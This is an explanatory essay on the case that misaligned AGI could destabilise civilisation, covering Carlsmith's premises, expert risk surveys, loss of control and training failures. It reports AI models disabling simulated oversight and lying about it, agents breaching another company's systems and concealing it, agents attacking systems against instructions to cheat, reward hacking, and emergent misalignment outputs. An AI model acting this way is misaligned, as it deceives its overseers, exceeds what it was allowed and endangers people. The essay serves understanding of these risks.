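# How misaligned AGI and its unforeseen consequences could destabilise civilisation

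## What the claim says and what counts as destabilising civilisation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can. Some AI researchers and philosophers think such a system could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that this could harm whole societies. They also think the danger is worse because nobody can predict exactly what form the harm would take.

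The claim is conditional, so a person can take it seriously without believing that AGI will arrive by some date or that it will certainly go wrong. Its defenders tend to argue from a chain of separate premises, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in 2022. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system could behave catastrophically without being conscious or hostile. On their account, the danger depends on what the system can do, what people permit it to do, and how good the safeguards around it are.

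### Systems, aims and training

Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Current products are called general-purpose AI, a looser term that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use in *International AI Safety Report 2026* for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps towards an aim. It carries out a step, checks the result and continues, often without human approval between steps, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Developers build agents by connecting a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer.

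Training can give such a system aims that differ from what its developers intended. A modern model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve later predictions. After weeks or months, this produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then adapts the model to a job. In reinforcement learning, a scoring process rewards some of the model's answers or actions and penalises others, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The score may reflect the preferences of human raters, or an automatic check that a program runs or a sum is correct. Developers choose the data and the score, but they don't write the system's aims into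 it; the aims are whatever tendencies the training strengthened. The score is only a measurable proxy for what developers want, so a model can score well without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues say that developers cannot fully predict or control the behaviour this process produces.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues or weighs aims in a way its makers did not intend. The term covers small failures as well as large ones. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot occasionally produced threats, including telling a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. Bengio and colleagues count this as misalignment because nobody intended the output, but they leave open whether such episodes are early signs of anything worse.

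### Three sources of harm

The claim that AGI could destabilise civilisation concerns misaligned systems and systems that follow their instructions faithfully but have effects nobody thought through. It does not depend on people misusing AI, as criminal groups do when they use a model for hacking, which is a large subject of its own.

Misuse, misalignment and unforeseen effects can overlap. Someone might deliberately direct a system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be freer, and misuse would then produce the outcome people fear from misalignment. A badly drawn instruction can also be hard to classify. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should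 have stopped six months earlier. The factory did exactly what it was programmed to do, which was not what the owner wanted. Whether this counts as misalignment or an unforeseen effect matters for the remedy, because a system that has learned the wrong aim can be retrained, whereas one that obeys a bad instruction needs a better instruction.

Some unforeseen effects arise without a bad instruction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people and institutions handing consequential decisions to automated systems one at a time, because the systems seem more capable or reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they may weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and change course.

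### From disruption to permanent loss

Destabilisation is damage to the institutions and systems a society runs on that is severe enough to threaten how the society functions. The society may recover from it, whereas an existential catastrophe is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent endpoints from recoverable disruption. The evidence needed to support a prediction differs for each outcome.

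| Outcome | What it means | What may survive | What an argument for it must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable disruption or catastrophe | Severe damage to economies, states or infrastructure | People, and enough capacity to rebuild | How a local failure spreads through a society |
| Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Permanent loss of the capacity for a viable civilised future | People, perhaps in large numbers | Why the survivors could never reorganise and rebuild |
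| Permanent disempowerment | Permanent loss of meaningful human influence over where civilisation goes | People, and even their prosperity | Why no realistic way of regaining influence remains |
| Extinction | No living member of *Homo sapiens* | No humans | Why scattered populations, some of them barely dependent on modern infrastructure, would all die |

Events need not pass through the rows in order. Endpoints can overlap, extinction could come without a separate stage of collapse, and disempowerment need not begin with a disaster. The number of deaths is a poor measure of where an outcome falls on the scale. A catastrophe that killed billions would fall short of extinction, and the survivors might have the knowledge and organisation to recover, while a healthy, well-fed population could be permanently disempowered. Duration is also a poor measure, since a collapse might last centuries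 and still be recoverable.

Much public argument slides from one row to another: an AI system does something alarming, and the alarm attaches itself to extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki resist the slide with a short piece of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E the event that at least one of the permanent endpoints occurs, and Q the probability of avoiding all of them given that the catastrophe has happened. Then:

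P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe bears on P(C) but does not determine Q, which depends on what survives and whether people can rebuild. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two people agree on a 20% chance of catastrophe. If one puts Q at 0.5, the first term is 10%; if the other puts it at 0.999, the term is 0.02%. Their estimates of a permanent catastrophe then differ by a factor of 500. A higher P(C) does raise the first term, so milder harms have some bearing on worse ones, but they cannot establish the claim by themselves. The last term covers permanent outcomes reached without any catastrophe, chiefly gradual disempowerment, and evidence about sudden disasters has little bearing on it.

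The same reasoning applies to sceptics. A critic who shows that AI would struggle to kill everyone has not shown that it couldn't wreck a payments system or leave elected governments with no real power.

The scheme is conceptual and includes no numbers. Permanence is also hard to establish, because a society that has not recovered by some date may still be able to later. Calling a loss of influence existential requires a judgement about whose influence matters, and which kinds.

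### A short history

Wiener's article grew out of a lecture given in December 1959. In it, Wiener disputed the assumption that people can always correct a machine they have made, citing a draughts-playing program that could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of learning. Wiener argued that if machines act faster than people can follow, human criticism may come far too late, because nobody will know in time when to switch the machine off. The makers therefore had to be certain, before they started it, that "the purpose put into the machine" was what they truly wanted and not just a showy imitation of it. In one of Wiener's examples, a learning machine put in charge of a push-button war would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

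The statistician I. J. Good (1965) added the idea of runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought human survival depended on building it early, and guessed that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry, as today's systems do.

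In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these remarks into a sustained argument. He reasoned that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final aim, and that many different aims would give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The worry reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument and mentioned no risk from AI other than extinction. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some newspapers suspected the companies of seeking publicity or friendly regulation.

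### What the International AI Safety Report says about loss of control

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a regular scientific assessment of AI. Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, which had more than a hundred expert contributors, as well as advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They name three factors that would allow it: AI systems have the capabilities to undermine human control, they have a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and their deployment gives them the opportunity.

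Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. In laboratory tests, some models had disabled simulated oversight and then produced false statements about it, but models that behaved in such ways typically failed in basic respects or researchers detected them. The evidence could not determine whether these tendencies would become dangerous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has since given loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading.

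The Safety Report relies on evidence from before December 2025, and part of its judgement is out of date. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN General Assembly had by then appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced their assessment of the breach. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together outside the laboratory. The panel offers two readings of the breach: a simpler one, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and a more serious one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel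 does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find that uncertainty reassuring.

The two assessments differ partly because they define loss of control differently. For the panel, it occurs when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses similar wording. A breach that people eventually halt could meet this definition but not the Safety Report's stricter one, which requires that no practical way to regain control remains. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the term in another way, arguing that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The strict definition is the relevant one for the permanent endpoints, and the Hugging Face breach did not meet it.

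### What AI agents can do in December 2026

When Bengio and colleagues finished gathering their evidence, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The length of task they could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months, and most experts agreed that AI could not carry out a project of several days on its own. On that trend, agents would now be able to complete tasks of a little over an hour and a half. They have improved faster than that, and now often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, though this is a looser standard than finishing it reliably. They can work alone or in large teams. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, Bengio also said that agents from leading companies had launched coordinated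 cyberattacks on their own, against instructions, to cheat on their assigned tasks.

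## The argument step by step, and the probabilities people put on it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case for concern into six premises and puts a probability on each. The argument covers one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and only the period up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date because many readers, or their children, should live to see whether the claims come true.

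### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world that accurately represents what gaining or keeping power would achieve. They could fall short of AGI, because they need to excel only at some tasks.

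The labels in the table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | What it asserts, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
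|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
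| 5. Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and readers were invited to substitute theirs. Carlsmith put 80% on incentives because he expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many jobs people want done, or to emerge anyway as systems grow more sophisticated. The other 20% is for the possibility that collections of narrow tools will do those jobs well enough.

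The premise that alignment is difficult could be false even if developers never achieve flawless alignment. Carlsmith counts a system as safe enough if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually meets, even if it would do so in others. Developers could therefore succeed by limiting what a system can do or where people use it. The premise also requires that dangerous systems look good enough for somebody to deploy. Such a system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards, or be so profitable that its owners deploy it in the hope of controlling it. Carlsmith put the probability that the premise is false at 60%, partly because training against visible power-seeking may be quite effective, and partly because ordinary testing should expose many faults.

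If alignment turns out to be that hard, Carlsmith expected less careful developers to deploy dangerous systems anyway and put pressure on their competitors to follow. This is the main reason he put the probability of power-seeking as high as 65%. The main reason he didn't put it higher is that smaller incidents would probably come first, and people might respond to them. He gave disempowerment a lower probability, 40%, because taking control of everything is much harder than doing great damage, and governments might act decisively once they had seen the damage.

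The last premise is a value judgement. Someone could reject it because they think the AI systems in charge would create a good future or, as Thorstad notes, that a future without humans would not be a catastrophe. Carlsmith replies that sharing power with AI may one day be right, but that people should choose it knowingly. Thorstad himself objects to the third and fourth premises, arguing that even if power is useful for many aims, this does not show that AI systems would pursue it to the point of disempowering everyone.

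The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to about 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised his estimate to more than 10% but didn't give new figures for the separate premises.

### Damage above a trillion dollars

The first four premises are enough for very large damage. On Carlsmith's figures, the chance of such damage is about 13.5%, more than two and a half times the chance of an existential catastrophe. The last two premises together come to 38% and correspond to the term (1 − Q) in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the chance that a catastrophe becomes permanent. Rejecting premise 5, on the grounds that people would always regain control, does not lower the 13.5%.

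A trillion dollars of damage is only a rough marker for destabilisation, though. Carlsmith likens it to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion, yet American institutions kept working through the pandemic. Damage just above the threshold, perhaps spread over several incidents and countries, might not destabilise any society, so the chance of destabilisation by this route is probably below 13.5%. But accidents, badly written instructions or gradual dependence on AI could also destabilise a society, and these would add to the total because Carlsmith didn't count them.

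The first two premises look stronger now than they did in 2021, since companies already sell agents that can often do a day's programming work. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that both premises are certain and the other figures stay where Carlsmith left them:

P(premises 3 and 4) = 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26

P(premises 3 to 6) = 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070 rises to 26%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe to almost 10%. Keeping the other figures fixed is artificial, because they may depend on when APS systems arrive. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for up to fifty years of research, and if APS systems arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to align them. Early arrival could also help if the first systems are weak enough that their failures serve as warnings.

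### Objections to the multiplication

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find that hard to imagine. Premise 5, for example, applies to a world where APS systems exist, safe ones are much harder to build, and dangerous ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite whatever warnings came first. In that world, a 40% chance that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity may be reasonable. Someone who instead estimated the chance from today's standpoint might say 10%, and using that figure by mistake would cut the final probability from 5.1% to 1.3%.

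Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls another problem the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so each added step lowers the total. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 97% give 83%, and few people can tell a 90% hunch from a 97% one. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by compressing the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%, and by restating it as a series of ways things could go well. The totals agreed, but this is weak evidence because Carlsmith had deliberately made the figures consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps. Shortening the argument also has a drawback, since one broad premise can hide several conditions that must all be true.

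The chain also leaves out some routes to the same catastrophe. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting all the APS conditions. Carlsmith therefore treated the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would have added a percentage point or two. The argument does not cover at all catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

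Most of these corrections raise the figure. Carlsmith's doubt about forecasts this specific is a reason to lower it, since detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. With low and high inputs for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood. A number that unstable is a weak basis for a decision. The premises are more useful for finding out where people disagree. If one person arrives at 1% and another at 40%, they can compare the probabilities they gave each premise.

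### Catastrophe as the default

*The Problem* (MIRI, 2024) reaches a far bleaker conclusion, that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that superintelligent systems will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such systems would then be lethally dangerous. It does not combine these steps into a chain of probabilities. The prediction is about what happens by default, since MIRI also thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

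MIRI and Carlsmith reach different conclusions partly because they start from different assumptions. Carlsmith's 5% estimate allows for the possibility that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, or that alignment methods improve in time. MIRI's conclusion is about the case where someone builds superintelligence with alignment methods much like today's. A reader could agree with MIRI about that case and still put the overall risk well below 50%, because they expect better methods or an effective ban.

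The rest is a disagreement about how a contest between people and machines would go. APS systems excel only at some tasks, and Carlsmith thought they might face monitoring, shortages of computing power and people with AI systems of their own. The superintelligence MIRI describes substantially surpasses people at everything, including military matters, and MIRI expects it to follow quickly after human-level AI because AI systems could speed up their own improvement. As evidence, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and surpassed every human player in three days, and transistors, which switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. If MIRI is right, Carlsmith's fifth premise almost follows from his fourth, because people would get no chance to learn from a first failure.

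The Go example gives MIRI's argument less support than it needs. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise it millions of times, which isn't possible for taking over an economy. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, sets out a three-step argument much like MIRI's in *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* and lists other gaps. People would be competing with the help of the latest technology, including AI, so a hostile system's lead might be small. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, leave even a very intelligent machine little room to outdo humans. Gaining power also depends on more than intelligence, and AI systems may lack much of the rest at first. AI Impacts judges the argument "suggestive but not watertight". These gaps weaken the case for MIRI's confidence more than they weaken an estimate like Carlsmith's, which already allows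 for them.

### Estimates from surveys and insiders

Several groups have asked for a number directly, without a chain of premises. In July 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, described a tournament it had run from June to October 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute rewarded accuracy and took the participants through four stages of discussion. The medians in the table below come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

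*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The first gave AI advances as the cause, the second gave human inability to control advanced AI, and the third repeated the first with a limit of 100 years.

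The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, whose panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked about AI-related catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It also described different futures for 2030, from a slow one in which AI is merely a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In another survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of Grace and colleagues' first question.

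Statements by individuals have reached more people than any of these. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026): "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger also said that current risks are low, according to Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026).

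| When | Who | Outcome | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Caused by AI by 2100: catastrophe; extinction | 12%; 3% |
| June–October 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Caused by AI by 2100: catastrophe; extinction | 2.1%; 0.38% |
| Autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% |
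| Autumn 2023 | 661 AI researchers | The same, from inability to control AI | 10% |
| Autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers | The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 5% |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Over 10% of people dead within five years, through AI, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| Published March 2026 | Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | About 50% |
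| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

### Why the numbers differ so much

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different outcomes. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves most people alive, and permanent disempowerment might kill nobody. Even allowing for that, Hubinger's estimate is well above the expert panel's. The panel's median for the rapid future was 5% by 2050, even though it covered a much milder outcome than extinction and a period more than twice as long. The estimates are all higher for smaller disasters. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters are not always less worried about AI than the experts, since their median for the same event was 70%.

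In the 2022 tournament, the experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, and the results are fairly close, at 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Estimates also depend heavily on expected progress, since the 2026 panel's figure for 2100 is five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario than in the slow one. The panel's members disagreed about whether earlier disasters would prompt protective laws in time, and the same doubt accounts for much of the 35% chance Carlsmith gives to premise 4 being false.

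The wording of the question also affects the answers. Researchers asked about extinction from an inability to control AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, though the first risk is part of the second and can't be more likely. Nobody answered both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the two medians can't both be right. In a related study described by Grace and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude apart depending on how the question was put, with much lower figures from those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The choice of average matters as well. The mean answer to Grace and colleagues' first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

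The estimates may also depend on who answers. The Harvard audience gave ten times the AI researchers' median on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives several likely causes for the gap, including small changes to the question and two years of AI progress, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are hardly a neutral sample. Carlsmith had a similar worry about friends and colleagues, most of whom were already concerned about AI.

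Familiarity with the arguments may also help explain why estimates differ. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts to explain such gaps. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for almost any final goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may make experts less concerned, but people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to study it.

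Even one person's figures can vary. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years is a reasonable number to give governments. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was above 50%.

### Critics of the estimates

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take Grace and colleagues' survey. He read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that such questions take the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction, and so promote the idea that AI is an extinction threat. Only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to critics that every respondent received two questions about extinction-like outcomes, and that four different wordings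 gave medians of 5% or 10%. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues add that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but it doesn't show how people who declined, like Dietterich, would have answered.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%, ahead of misuse and misinformation. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

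This is good evidence that few researchers were thinking mainly about extinction in 2024. It doesn't contradict the median of 5%, though, because a person can think there is a one-in-twenty chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already. The 3% also excludes related worries about alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately, at 4%.

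In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks that arguing over the numbers misses the point. He complains that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand. When Coxon and Hubinger spoke out, he says, journalists mostly assumed that the people who make a technology must know best, and few asked where the claims came from.

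Ball is right about the authority, because building AI systems doesn't teach anyone to forecast their effects on society. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. Hubinger's 10% deserves only as much weight as the reasons behind it. But the industry did not invent the worry, since Wiener and Good were already writing about it in the 1960s. A self-serving story can also be true, and anyone who rejects Carlsmith's conclusion still has to say which premise is wrong.

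## How a system comes to pursue aims nobody intended

Carlsmith's premise that alignment is difficult depends on what training does to a system. Training can produce unintended aims if the reward measures the wrong thing, if the system learns the wrong lesson from a correct reward, or if bad behaviour learned in one narrow task spreads to others. Researchers have produced all three in experiments. In July 2026, agents trying to do well in a test at OpenAI harmed another company.

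### When the score and the aim come apart

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. Boats earn points by hitting targets along the course, so a good racer usually scores well. The program learned to circle through the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. In an example from Thorstad, designers rewarded an agent for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

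Both rewards were reasonable measures of ordinary behaviour, since someone who plays the game normally earns more points by racing better. But during training the system tries many things that no ordinary player would think of, and training strengthens whatever scores highest. Some of that behaviour scores well for reasons unrelated to racing. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

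### The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

How much damage a flawed proxy does depends on the kind of error it contains. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score U as the sum of the true value V and an error X:

U = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent, and that both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with an average of zero and the same variance. A developer picks an option that scores 4. Since V and X have the same distribution, neither is likelier than the other to have contributed more to the total, so their expected contributions are equal. They add up to 4, so each must be 2. The general formula is:

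E(V | U = 4) = 4 × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2

The developer can expect a true value of half the score. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value would be only 1. Choosing by the score is still worthwhile. In the first case, an option scoring 8 has an expected true value of 4, so pushing the score higher keeps producing real gains, though they are always smaller than the gains in score.

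This reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare, as they are under a normal distribution, which statisticians call light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common. Height is light-tailed, so if two strangers have a combined height of four metres, both are probably tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if they have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Similarly, when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely results from one enormous error.

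Suppose the true value is still normal with a variance of 1, but the chance that the error exceeds any number x above 1 is 1/x². The error then exceeds 10 in one case in a hundred, while the true value exceeds 10 in fewer than one case in 10²³. Almost every option that scores above 10 therefore does so because of error.

| Options kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
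|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 10 | Over 5 | About 0.2 |
| Score of at least 100 | Over 50 | About 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues prove a general result: if the error in a score is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected options falls back towards the average of all the options as the required score rises. In the limit, the selected options are on average no better or worse than ones picked at random, so the result does not by itself predict harm. Harm requires a trade-off between the error and the true value, for example when a system raises its score using resources it could have spent on the real task.

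Developers often try to contain the problem by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the errors in the model's scores are heavy-tailed. The model could behave as before nearly all the time but occasionally give an answer whose score is enormous and mistaken. Its average score would then be very high and the penalty tiny, but its answers would be no more useful than before.

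The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers, and the scores looked light-tailed. They also note that this kind of failure can't happen when the score has an upper limit, and many programming tasks are graded only pass or fail. But a system can still cheat when its score is limited. If a task is impossible, the system can pass only by cheating, so rewarding a pass rewards cheating.

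### The right score and the wrong lesson

A system can learn the wrong aim even when its reward is exactly right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue collecting keys as well as opening chests. In training, an agent that picked up keys also opened chests, so the reward did not distinguish between the two aims. When researchers moved the agent to a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop trees as fast as possible in a place where they were plentiful, and it caused deforestation in new environments.

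The score in the keys example already counted the right thing, so a more accurate one would not have helped. The agent needed training situations in which collecting keys and opening chests conflicted. Developers can provide such situations only for conflicts they have thought of, and thinking of them becomes harder as systems take on more kinds of work.

A model that earns a reward by exploiting a faulty test, which is known as reward hacking, might learn only that trick, or it might learn to look for whatever raises its score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which models learned low-stakes cheats and then found new ones in other environments. Some of these models also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores.

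### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw the user was not told about. The model's answers to questions that had nothing to do with code changed too. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and called for the eradication of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

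Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code framed as educational. The second control is more informative because it suggests that flawed code does not harm a model's character when there is an innocent reason for writing it. Models seem to generalise the sort of conduct that the examples imply.

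Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the test on four model families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 93 | 82 | 61 |
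| Qwen3.5 | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score in every model family. Secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline comes from the fine-tuning itself.

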